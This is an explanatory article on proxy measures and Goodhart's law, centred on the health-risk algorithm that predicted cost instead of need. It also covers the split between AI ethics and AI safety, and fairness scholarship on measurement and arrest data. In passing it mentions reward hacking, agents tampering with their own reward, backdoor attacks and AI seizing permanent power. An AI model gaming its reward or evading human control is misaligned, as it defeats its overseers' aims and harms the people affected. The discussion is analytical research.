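# AI ethics researchers on proxy harms and existential risk

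## Proxies, AI ethics and AI safety: the background

AI ethics and AI safety are two research communities that study how artificial intelligence causes harm and how to prevent it. AI ethics centres on fairness, accountability and the social effects of systems already in use, while AI safety centres on severe failures of capable systems, up to the loss of human control. Both communities have spent years studying systems that score well on a number meant to stand in for what people want, but do badly on what people wanted.

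They even use each other's examples. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a survey of how AI could lead to disaster on the largest scale, illustrates this failure with standardised school tests and with a 2019 study of a health-risk algorithm that predicted what patients would cost instead of how much care they needed. That study is a standard reference in work on fairness. The borrowing runs the other way too. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, treat the damage done by metrics as a grand challenge for AI ethics, and they cite alignment researchers on the ways a stand-in measure can break. (Alignment research is the part of AI safety that tries to make systems pursue the goals their makers intended.)

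The two groups agree on how proxy measures fail but draw very different conclusions. Many alignment researchers see these failures as an early, small version of what could go fatally wrong with much more capable systems. Many of the best-known scholars in AI ethics reject that inference, and in 2023 the disagreement became a public quarrel over open letters on AI risk. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) suggests that the disagreement comes partly from different expectations about AI progress. People on the alignment side generally think continued progress will eventually make uncontrollable autonomous agents possible, while people on the ethics side put the chance of that in the foreseeable future at close to zero.

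### Target, proxy and label

Suppose a school district wants to know which of its teachers teach well. Good teaching is the target, the thing the district cares about. The district can't measure it directly, so it uses pupils' test scores as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the target.

Test scores are a plausible proxy for teaching quality because, other things being equal, pupils with good teachers learn more and score higher. But scores also depend on pupils' lives at home, on last year's teacher, and on how closely the lessons follow the test.

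Now suppose the district buys software to predict which applicants will make good teachers. A prediction model learns from past cases, each with a recorded outcome, called the label, that the model is trained to predict. Here the label would probably be the change in pupils' scores under each teacher, so the model would learn to predict changes in scores, whatever the vendor calls its output. In this example, the label and the proxy are the same number.

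The gap between label and target is easy to miss when both have the same name. Thomas and Uminsky describe a case in which the researchers Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer searched electronic medical records for the factors that best predicted a future stroke. Several of the strongest predictors, including accidental injury and colonoscopy, made no sense as risk factors. The records contained no direct observation of strokes, only a billing code that a patient got by having access to care, going to a doctor, receiving the right tests and having someone enter the diagnosis. The model had therefore largely identified people who use a lot of health care. Insurance, time off work and bias in diagnosis all affect who receives the code.

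### Goodhart's law

The label in the stroke data was a poor proxy from the start, even though nobody was gaming it. A proxy can also start out good and become unreliable because people act on it. This is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart.

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In 1971 the British authorities adopted a new approach to managing money and credit, and Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, calls the experience of running it "troublesome and at times unhappy". Other countries had similar trouble. *Goodhart's law* (2018), an online reposting of what appears to be Goodhart's own encyclopedia entry, explains that central banks want low inflation but cannot set it directly, so they look for something they have a better chance of managing. In the early 1970s many chose the quantity of money. Money can be measured in several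 ways, and each country tended to choose the measure that had until then moved most steadily with national income in cash terms, and hence with prices.

By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Some decline was to be expected after an oil shock, a jump in inflation and a property boom and bust, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen to steer by. Part of that would happen even if nobody changed their behaviour, because the series with the best record owes some of it to luck, which doesn't last. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it to control something. By Goodhart's own account, the line was half-joking and rested on limited observation, with no deeper analysis.

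Goodhart explains why the pattern is so widespread in terms of incentives. People who are governed by a measure have a reason to change their behavior to hit the target. Goodhart's second, less familiar point is that the authority that set the target also wants to show success, so it may not intervene when it notices someone manipulating the result.

Most people quote a shorter version, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote in 1997: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Parker, Parsons and Azevedo note in *Goodhart's Law* that she was writing about examination performance. Her "target" is a goal attached to the measure, such as a pass rate that a school has to reach, whereas the target in discussions of proxies is what the measure stands for, such as good teaching. In those terms, the law is that a proxy tends to stop tracking its target once people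 start optimising the proxy.

Thomas and Uminsky report that when American education policy began to rely on test scores as the main way of judging teachers, cheating scandals followed in Georgia, Indiana, Massachusetts, Nevada, Virginia, Texas and elsewhere, with teachers and principals altering pupils' scores. The cheating also harmed honest teachers. If one teacher inflates a class's scores and the next reports them honestly, the pupils appear to have got worse under the honest teacher, who may lose the job as a result.

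Thomas and Uminsky then turn to AI. Training a neural network means adjusting its internal numbers until some measure of error on the training data becomes small. Because the goal of this procedure is itself a measure, they expect AI to heighten the risks of optimising metrics. That seems right, but Goodhart's law only describes a tendency, and we can't use it to estimate how far proxy and target will diverge or how much harm will follow. The law is consistent with a teacher being sacked and with enormously worse harms. Forecasting catastrophe from it, or dismissing such a forecast, requires further premises about the system doing the optimising and the people around it.

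### The two communities

AI ethics has two main conferences, and both first met in February 2018. AIES, on AI, ethics and society, met in New Orleans. Three weeks later, the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (now FAccT, originally FAT*) opened at New York University's law school. According to the announcement on the ACM FAccT website, the conference grew out of a workshop that had run for over four years. It would feature 17 peer-reviewed papers and bring together more than 450 people from computing, law, social science and public policy. The conference's two prize-winning papers were a mathematical study of the trade-off between fairness and accuracy and a case study of a risk-prediction tool that helps screen calls to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

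AI safety research is harder to locate. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the AI ethics and AI safety literature and found no peer-reviewed conference devoted to safety alone. They started from an existing collection of peer-reviewed safety papers and added work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, because the newest safety research often comes out as preprints and blog posts. Much of the discussion happens on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. The two communities argue with each other on social media, at conferences, in preprints and through public wagers (*Measuring the Machine*, 2026).

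The two fields differ in their origins as much as in their venues. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the dangers of machines far more capable than people. The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned those worries into a technical agenda of five problems, including reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to collect its reward signal without doing the job. AI ethics grew out of critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology, and from early on its researchers studied who is harmed when institutions use algorithms.

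An ethics researcher might ask whether a hiring tool rejects qualified applicants from one group more often than those from another, and whether those applicants can appeal. A safety researcher might ask whether a model that behaved well in testing will behave well in unfamiliar conditions, or whether an agent could tamper with its own reward. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found a similar difference in the vocabulary of the two fields. The ethics papers use terms such as racial disparity, facial recognition and lack of recourse, while the safety papers use terms such as catastrophic risk, backdoor attacks (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) and errors on unfamiliar data.

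Researchers in the two fields also differ, though less neatly, in what they count as good evidence. A typical ethics study uses an audit, a case study or interviews to document harm to people from a system in use. Safety researchers mostly try to anticipate harms, and they rely on benchmarks, formal argument and experiments with models in artificial settings. One technical researcher interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) described the aim as trying to "front-run against hypothetical harms".

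Bo and colleagues also surveyed 93 researchers on what kinds of study are useful for different risks. They divided research into technical, sociotechnical, governance and normative work, categories that do not correspond exactly to safety and ethics. Sociotechnical work treats a system as the software together with the people, organisations and incentives around it. For serious harms already under way, sociotechnical researchers rated studies with human participants about 0.74 points more useful than studies without them. This preference was 0.32 points smaller among technical researchers, and across the sample it was smaller by about the same amount for future harms. The difference between the two groups is real but moderate, and some technical researchers also criticise easy numbers. One who works in industry complained of an "obsession with a single metric" and said that the scales behind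 some benchmarks were arbitrary. The survey drew mainly on one conference that brings safety and ethics researchers together, so it probably missed those least willing to engage with the other field.

### What makes a risk existential

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In the second case, people survive but can never again steer their own future, for instance because AI systems hold all the power and nobody can take it back.

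An existential catastrophe differs from other disasters because it is permanent. The Black Death killed about a third of Europe's people, perhaps more, but it was not existential by this definition because the population recovered over the following centuries. A future pandemic or war could kill far more people and still not meet the definition if the survivors could rebuild. Writers on AI often use "catastrophic" for both permanent and recoverable disasters, so a paper about catastrophic risk need not be about extinction.

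"Recoverable" describes humanity as a whole, so a harm can be recoverable even when a patient dies because an algorithm put them too far down a list. The definition also doesn't settle which harms deserve attention first. One person may prioritize existential risks because extinction would also prevent future generations from living, while another may prioritize present and certain harms, especially when they fall on people who are already badly off.

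The definition creates a problem of evidence. Researchers can document the damage a biased algorithm has done and then press for a correction, but nobody could do this after human extinction. Anyone who takes that possibility seriously has to argue from theory and from smaller failures, a kind of inference that many ethics scholars distrust.

### How rough the labels are

Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, characterises AI safety by its focus on existential risk, while calling its difference from AI ethics mostly one of emphasis. This characterisation fits the field's origins but is too narrow to describe its everyday work. Much safety research concerns software bugs, robustness and security, and can be useful to people who never think about extinction.

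The terms used for the two sides are also a problem. Bristow and colleagues point out that reserving "safety" for extinction implies that a biased policing tool is not a safety matter for the people it affects. Using "ethics" for only one side is also misleading, because concern for people in the distant future is itself an ethical position. The older contrast between "near-term" and "long-term" risk no longer fits well, because discrimination will persist for a long time and, as Häggström observed in 2024, many experts already expected the critical breakthroughs in AI within years.

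AIES included both AI ethics and AI safety from the beginning. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh count it as one of the two main venues of AI ethics. Its founding call for papers, *AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*, invited work on "Human-level AI" and "Controlling AI" alongside fairness and transparency. According to the conference's *Program Guide* (2018), the sponsors included the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Future of Life Institute, and the public opening panel was about superhuman intelligence. A session on value alignment ran directly before one on bias and fairness. The programme committee included Stuart Russell, whose later book *Human Compatible* became a standard introduction to AI existential risk, and Victoria Krakovna, who keeps a well-known list of AI systems that met their objectives in unintended ways. Any study that sorts researchers by venue will therefore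 mix the two fields.

Many people belong to both communities. Häggström has aspired to work in both, though he admits his heart is on the safety side. Roytburg and Miller classed about half of the authors with two or more papers as mixed, but they did so by counting keywords, which can be weak evidence of an author's commitments.

Researchers can document proxy harms without taking a view on extinction. Someone who accepts every case that Thomas and Uminsky collect can think AI is likely to kill everyone, think it very unlikely, or have no opinion. Scholars can also reject talk of extinction without having studied a faulty proxy. A study of a faulty proxy is evidence about a particular system and the institution that used it, so its author's views on extinction need separate arguments. Some prominent people in AI ethics have both documented proxy harms and rejected talk of extinction, which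 can make their case studies look like part of the case against existential risk.

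## The health-risk algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

The best-known case study of a faulty proxy concerns software that American hospitals and insurers use to decide which patients get extra help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. This happened because the developer had trained the model to predict what a patient would cost, while hospitals used the score to judge how much care the patient needed.

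Companies tend to keep such software secret, so most researchers study it from outside and can find a disparity but rarely explain it. In this case, the researchers had the algorithm's scores and inputs, the outcome the developer had trained it to predict, and the patients' medical records, so they could trace the disparity to a single design decision.

### Rationing extra care

The software scores patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which are meant to give people with complex health needs attention from dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use risk scores to choose who gets in. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year, and the one in the study is among the largest.

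Ideally, a hospital would enrol the patients who would benefit most from the programme. That is hard to estimate because it means comparing how each patient would fare with and without the extra help. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and developers use future cost as a proxy for future need. Either step could go wrong. For example, a patient may be very ill with a disease for which more nursing appointments do little. The study tests only the second step, the use of cost as a proxy for need.

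The data came from a large academic hospital and covered primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. The main sample had 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White with no other race or ethnicity. About 71% of them had commercial insurance and the rest had Medicare, the federal insurance that mainly covers older people. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile. If the score was above the 55th percentile, it sent information to the patient's primary care doctor and asked the doctor to consider enrolling the patient.

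### Sicker at the same score

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the number of active chronic conditions in Black and White patients with equal scores. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average, about 26% more than White patients, who had 3.8.

Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. They had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, as well as higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 points higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over the preceding months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Using earlier trials and long-term studies, the researchers projected that gaps of this size would mean differences in death rates of 7.6% and 30% respectively. The study did not measure how many patients got worse or died because a low score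 kept them out of the programme.

An auditor who checked only whether Black patients were getting their proportional share would have missed the problem. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold, and their average score was slightly higher than that of White patients. But they were also much sicker, with an average of 1.9 active conditions compared with 1.2 for White patients, so a share in line with need would have been even larger.

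The number of recorded conditions is also a proxy for need and, like the stroke billing code, depends on patients getting to a doctor. Black patients in the sample had fewer outpatient visits (4.3 a year against 4.9) despite being sicker. If some of their illnesses went undiagnosed, the true gap was wider than the measured one. This is a problem of construct validity, which is how well a measurement captures the concept it is meant to measure. The blood tests help because they don't depend on a doctor recording a diagnosis.

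### Why accurate predictions caused the bias

The model used a year of insurance claims to predict the next year's total medical spending. Its inputs included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed past costs. The developer deliberately left out race.

Black and White patients with similar scores went on to have similar costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A score is calibrated across groups when people with the same score have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to. This score was nearly calibrated for cost but badly miscalibrated for health.

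Both things can be true because the health system spent less on Black patients who were equally ill. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, it spent an average of $1,801 a year less on Black patients. The gap narrowed to $1,144 when comparing patients with the same specific illnesses. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

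An example with invented numbers shows how this turns into bias. Suppose a hospital spends $2,000 a year per chronic condition on patients in group A and $1,600 on patients in group B. It admits anyone whose predicted cost is at least $8,000, and its model predicts every patient's cost perfectly.

A patient in group A reaches the $8,000 cut-off with four conditions, while a patient in group B needs five. The model correctly predicts that someone in group B with four conditions will cost $6,400, so the hospital turns that person away. A check on the cost predictions would find no error for either group. In general, a patient qualifies once the number of conditions reaches the cut-off divided by the spending per condition, so patients have to be sicker to get in if the hospital spends less per condition on their group.

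Making the model better at predicting cost cannot solve this. Obermeyer and colleagues write that when spending is unequal in this way, "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health." Leaving out race doesn't solve it either, because a patient's past bills and procedures already reflect the lower spending. Unlike in the school cheating scandals, no one was gaming the measure.

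Everyone in the sample was insured, so lack of insurance can't explain why the health system spent less on Black patients. The researchers draw two broad possible explanations from earlier work. Poorer patients may find it harder to get to a clinic, take time off work or arrange child care, and in the United States poverty is correlated with race. Race may also matter more directly, through discrimination by doctors or patients' distrust of medicine. In one trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, those who saw a Black doctor took up significantly more of the recommended preventive care. The hospital data establish the spending gap, but they can't show how much each cause contributed to it.

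### What changed when the researchers changed the label

The developer's choice of cost as the label was conventional. Sicker people generally cost more, and the programmes exist partly to save money. The Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of the ten most widely used algorithms of this type by how well they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies built similar tools. Cost was also convenient because the figures are available in many data sets and need no cleaning, Obermeyer told Scientific American (*Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*).

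To see how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way and on the same hospital's data, again leaving out race. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (spending on emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. They trained each model on two-thirds of the data and tested it on the rest. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile of risk.

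| Label the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models differ only modestly in how well they find costly or sick patients, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first row to the last. The researchers call this label choice bias, which is error that differs between groups because the label tracks the target less well for some of them.

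A model trained to predict chronic conditions instead of total cost is worse at finding the most expensive patients, but that may matter little to a hospital running a care management programme. The evidence that Obermeyer and colleagues cite suggests that these programmes don't reduce overall spending. They mainly prevent sudden deteriorations that end in emergency care, and they raise spending on primary care and help at home. On avoidable costs, the model that predicts conditions did almost as well as the model that predicts total cost (18.2% against 18.7%).

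Doctors made many of the enrolment decisions and so could have corrected the scores, but they changed the racial mix very little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Obermeyer and colleagues say that doctors redressed a small part of the bias, but by their own statistical test the difference could easily be chance (P = 0.83). Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have raised the Black share to 26.9%, and choosing them without regard to the original score would have raised it to 29.2%.

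The doctors also didn't seem to be finding much sicker patients of any race. The people who enrolled had 3.3% of all active chronic conditions in the sample. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have captured 3.4%, and choosing by predicted health would have captured 7.6%. The doctors may not be responsible for all of this, since enrolment also depended on administrative matters such as which clinic a patient used and whether the patient had been continuously insured. Still, having a doctor review the scores provided little protection in this case.

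The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The company repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and found the same bias. It calculated that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores.

The two teams then tried a different label, an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the rest of the model. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The journal *Science* printed a summary with the paper stating that reformulating the algorithm "eliminates" the bias. This overstates the result, because about a sixth of the excess remained. The test was also limited to stored records. When the paper came out, the company and the researchers, who were unpaid, were still working on a better version and hoped to include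 it in a later round of development.

People often quote another figure from the study, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5% in the share of Black patients above the automatic threshold. This rise comes from a simulation, not from relabelling. The researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation measures the disparity using illnesses the researchers already knew about, whereas a working model has to predict them. It also swapped patients only between the two racial groups, so a sick White patient just below the threshold stayed there. This is probably partly why 46.5% is so much higher than the share that any of the trained models produced.

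### Two views of the same result

Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that "label biases are fixable". They say the fix requires better labels, rather than a new statistical technique for removing the influence of race, and that producing those labels requires knowledge of the field, the right data and a willingness to experiment. They note that private companies already invest heavily in labels for predicting consumer behavior. Their conclusion does not settle whether better labels are available in other areas, such as policing or hiring.

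They also clearly favour using such systems. Obermeyer told Scientific American that medicine involves far too many variables for people to manage alone and that "we really do need AI". He said the paper was meant to show where the problem lay and how to fix it, and added that humans are biased too. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who was not involved in the study, praised the team for working with the company. Eight large health insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment to the magazine.

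Ruha Benjamin, a professor of African American studies at Princeton University, discussed the study in a commentary in the same issue of *Science*, *Assessing risk, automating racism* (2019). She praised the study for showing how a "seemingly benign" choice of label can lead to life-threatening results, but criticized its explanation of why Black patients use less care. Obermeyer and colleagues had attributed this to something about Black patients' interactions with the health system. Benjamin replied that the cause is racism, in institutions as well as between individuals, and that it is more accurate to say Black patients are "valued less" than that they cost less.

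Benjamin made a similar point about trust. Researchers who attribute Black patients' low use of care to distrust treat the patients' attitude as the problem, but she thinks the problem is that medicine has not earned their trust. Even the usual name of the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men's syphilis untreated, obscures who was responsible because it omits the US Public Health Service, which was named in the official title.

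Benjamin connected the algorithm with this history by imagining a modern risk score in use in 1951, when Henrietta Lacks, a Black mother of five, went to Johns Hopkins Hospital with pain and bleeding. The score is based on expected cost, and hospitals have spent little on Black patients, so it underestimates how much care Lacks needs. The hospital sends her home, her cancer advances before she returns, and she dies. The real Lacks also died, after treatment in a ward segregated by law and custom. Benjamin uses the term "New Jim Code" for automated systems that hide, speed up and deepen racial discrimination while appearing neutral. The name plays on Jim Crow, the American system of legal segregation. In her account, records from the older system become data for the newer one.

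The two views suggest different ways to treat groups A and B equally in the invented hospital from earlier. One is to admit patients by their number of conditions, as Obermeyer and colleagues propose, so that everyone with four gets in. The other is to spend $2,000 per condition on both groups, after which the original cost predictor would also admit everyone with four. Benjamin makes this argument when she writes that if institutions valued Black people more, the same tool might work similarly for all.

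Relabelling alone would leave most of the spending gap in place, since the programme takes only a small fraction of patients. But a company can relabel a model far sooner than a country can equalise its medical care, and sick patients would benefit in the meantime. So there is little reason to choose between the two, and Benjamin does not argue against better labels. In a later talk, covered in CASW's *Racism is no glitch, Benjamin tells science writers*, she said that technologies can be improved but are not the ultimate solution to structural racism.

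Benjamin goes further than the study, which measured a spending gap but left its causes open. Her account of those causes rests on other historical and social research. She may be right, but someone could accept every number in the study and still disagree with her about how much of the gap comes from discrimination by doctors and how much from poverty. She would probably regard much of that poverty as a product of racism as well.

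Benjamin also doubted that rules imposed from above would be enough. Facebook prohibited housing advertisers from excluding people by race, yet when journalists submitted ads that did so, the company approved them within minutes. She wanted tools for examining how institutions produce risk, as well as tools for assessing individual patients, so that the public could hold the institutions accountable.

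### American rules on clinical algorithms

In May 2024, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a rule that covers this kind of software, which predicts patients' risk and ranks them for care programmes. The rule implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. Section 92.210 of the rule covers "Nondiscrimination in the Use of Patient Care Decision Support Tools". According to Fierce Healthcare, these include tools for "risk prediction" and "allocation of resources", and the rule extends to algorithms that insurers use.

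ADA News' *New federal rules on nondiscrimination in health care* explains that organisations that use clinical algorithms and other AI tools must check whether those tools discriminate, and act to reduce any discrimination they find. So a hospital can't assume that a score is fair just because the vendor left out race.

In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule that concerned gender identity. The government's notice of the decision, published in June (Federal Register, 2026), does not list Section 92.210 among the affected provisions and states that the rest of the rule remains in force.

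A change to another civil rights regulation may matter more. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in any programme with federal funding. For decades, HHS regulations under Title VI also covered disparate impact, so a practice could be unlawful if it harmed one racial group more than another, even unintentionally. On July 23, 2026, HHS announced a final rule ending that form of liability, effective immediately. The department will still consider statistical disparities, but only as part of the evidence for intentional discrimination.

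The cost algorithm is close to a textbook example of disparate impact. The developer left out race, chose a label that was standard in the industry and, as far as the study shows, did not mean to disadvantage anyone. Under the new Title VI rule, a gap of 4.8 conditions to 3.8 would not by itself make a hospital liable. Patients already depended on the government to enforce the old provisions. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals could not sue over disparate impact under Title VI. The government has now given up that enforcement.

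The July rule covers only Title VI, so it did not repeal § 92.210. Milbank Memorial Fund's *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI*, an opinion piece critical of the administration, lists Section 1557 among the later laws that also adopted a disparate-impact approach. On that reading, hospitals must still look for unintended racial gaps in their tools, but it is less clear that anyone will make them do so. LeadingAge quotes the department as saying that disparate-impact liability "raises serious constitutional concerns", so the department seems unlikely to pursue hospitals for unintended disparities under Section 1557.

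HHS has also been cutting back what software companies must tell hospitals. From January 2025, companies whose electronic health record software offered a predictive tool had to tell users 31 facts about the tool to keep the software's federal certification. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these included who built the tool, what data it learned from, how its developers validated it, how well it performed and what its known risks were. A careful reader of such a list might well have noticed that a score sold as a measure of need had come from spending data. The requirement applied only to tools offered through certified record software, so it would not necessarily have covered an insurer running a separate model on its own claims data.

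ONC, the HHS office responsible for health information technology, decided to drop these disclosures, often called AI "model cards". Its proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would have removed 34 of the 60 criteria for certifying health software. The final version, which came out in October 2026, removed only 14 but still dropped the model cards. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, attributes the $1.55 billion in savings to the whole package, so dropping the model cards accounts for only part of them.

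Most of ONC's rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), takes effect 60 days after its publication on October 28, and the rest on January 1, 2027. From then on, hospitals will still have a legal duty to look for discrimination in the tools they use, but certification will no longer require vendors to give them the model cards that could help them find it.

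## How fairness and accountability scholars explain proxy harm

Scholars of fairness and accountability have a general explanation of how developers come to choose bad labels, as the developer of the cost algorithm did. An organisation starts with a vague aim, looks for something in its records that resembles the aim, trains a model to predict that record, and makes decisions from the predictions. Errors can occur at any step, but the usual tests only check how well the model predicts the record.

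### From a vague aim to a decision

Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe six months of fieldwork at a large American e-commerce and media company, where one of them worked on the data science team. A subsidiary they call CarCorp sold car dealers "leads", the details of people who wanted a car loan but had poor credit or little credit history. CarCorp's project manager wanted to improve the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

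Nobody had a definition of a good lead. The staff settled on a person whom a given dealer would be willing to finance, but few dealers shared records of their past decisions. Credit scores seemed the best substitute, since dealers rely on them heavily. CarCorp had approximate score ranges for only about 10% of its leads, and the ranges from different suppliers overlapped. The business analysts then pointed out that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chance of getting a loan, so the task became to predict whether each person's score passed that mark.

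The company used the credit score as a proxy for the dealer's decision, which was itself a proxy for the quality of the lead. The models did little better than chance, partly because many people had scores between 476 and 525, on either side of the cutoff, and the company halted the project.

The change of label also changed who could be harmed. Under the first plan, CarCorp would have sent most people to the dealer most likely to lend to them. Under the second, it would have excluded everyone scoring below 500, including people whom some dealers might have financed. But the first plan would have copied any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions. Passi and Barocas don't think either plan is obviously fairer. They found that the staff never debated the question in ethical terms and chose mostly on the basis of cost and the available data.

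Even a sensible label may be less accurate for some groups than for others. The test data usually come from the same records as the training data, so a model that reproduces the label's errors still scores well. Passi and Barocas write that in this situation "there is simply no way to know when the model is making mistakes". That is true for anyone who has only those records, but Obermeyer and colleagues also had blood tests, which allowed them to find the error in the cost algorithm.

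A decision based on a prediction can fail even when the label is perfect. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) describe a student who is very likely to drop out because of a planned move to another city. The prediction is right, but extra support would do more for a student who is struggling. They also cite a hospital model that rated patients with asthma as less likely to need readmission. Those patients did well because hospitals tended to put them in intensive care, so a hospital that used the score to give them less care would remove the reason for their low risk.

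### Testing a measurement

Social scientists have long had to measure constructs, which are things they can't observe, such as intelligence or political ideology. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue that many of the harms in the fairness literature come from a mismatch between a construct and the way a system measures it. Computer scientists tend to treat the two as the same, so they don't look for the mismatch. Jacobs and Wallach want them to borrow two checks from social science, reliability and construct validity.

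A measurement is reliable if it stays the same when what it measures hasn't changed. A model that estimated teachers' effect on test scores gave Tim Clifford, a respected New York teacher with 26 years' experience, 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Britain's Universal Credit benefits system had a similar fault. If a claimant received monthly wages of £1,000 on March 30 and again on April 29, the system could count both payments in one month and calculate benefits as if the claimant earned £2,000.

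Validity is harder to establish and always a matter of degree. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects.

| Aspect of validity | Question | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | A good teacher's score jumps from 6 to 96 |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole target and nothing else? | Arrest records omit many crimes and include false arrests |
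| Convergent | Does it agree with established measures of the same thing? | A teacher scores badly despite excellent reviews from colleagues and parents |
| Discriminant | Does it pick up something it shouldn't? | A measure of social status turns out to match gender perfectly |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that went unused in the measure? | Patients with equal predicted costs differ in health |
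| Hypothesis | Does it fit what researchers have reason to believe about the target? | Low income usually goes with poor health, but not among students from wealthy families |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Schools teach to the test |

These tests are easy to misapply. Only 18% of the patients the cost algorithm selected were Black, which Jacobs and Wallach count against its discriminant validity. But 18% was more than Black patients' share of the sample, and the bias appeared only in comparisons of patients with equal scores, which Jacobs and Wallach list under predictive validity. They themselves warn that two crime-prediction tools may agree closely because both rely on arrests.

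Consequential validity differs from other kinds of validity because an accurate measurement can lack it. For example, a designer who measures people's standing height accurately and uses it to set the height of a kitchen worktop may put the worktop out of reach of someone in a wheelchair. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that people shouldn't use a measurement where its consequences would compromise values they want to uphold. Validity is therefore partly an ethical question, so two people who agree on all the data could still disagree about whether a measurement is valid.

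### Arrest as a proxy for crime

American courts use a tool called COMPAS to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Its developer defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than White defendants. The developer replied that a high score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Researchers then showed that a tool cannot meet both standards of fairness when the groups reoffend at different rates, and a large technical literature followed. But both sides had measured reoffending by arrests, and much of that literature also treated re-arrest as an accurate record of who had reoffended.

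Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, checked this assumption for violent crime. They used police reports from 16 US states for 2007 to 2016 and kept about 3.5 million incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or White. They calculated how often an offence led to an arrest.

Police made an arrest in 56% of cases with a White offender and 42% of cases with a Black offender. The gap was widest for robbery (36% against 19%) and aggravated assault (62% against 44%), and small for murder (73% against 67%) and rape (27% against 25%).

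Most of the gap in arrest rates between Black and White offenders comes from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54% in and around Nashville. Within each area, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates, but Memphis had 51% of Tennessee's cases with Black offenders and only 5% of those with White offenders. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into cases with Black victims, or that people in heavily policed Black communities may be less willing to help police. The data can't show which explanation is right. They also leave out unreported crimes, and some of the people arrested may have been innocent.

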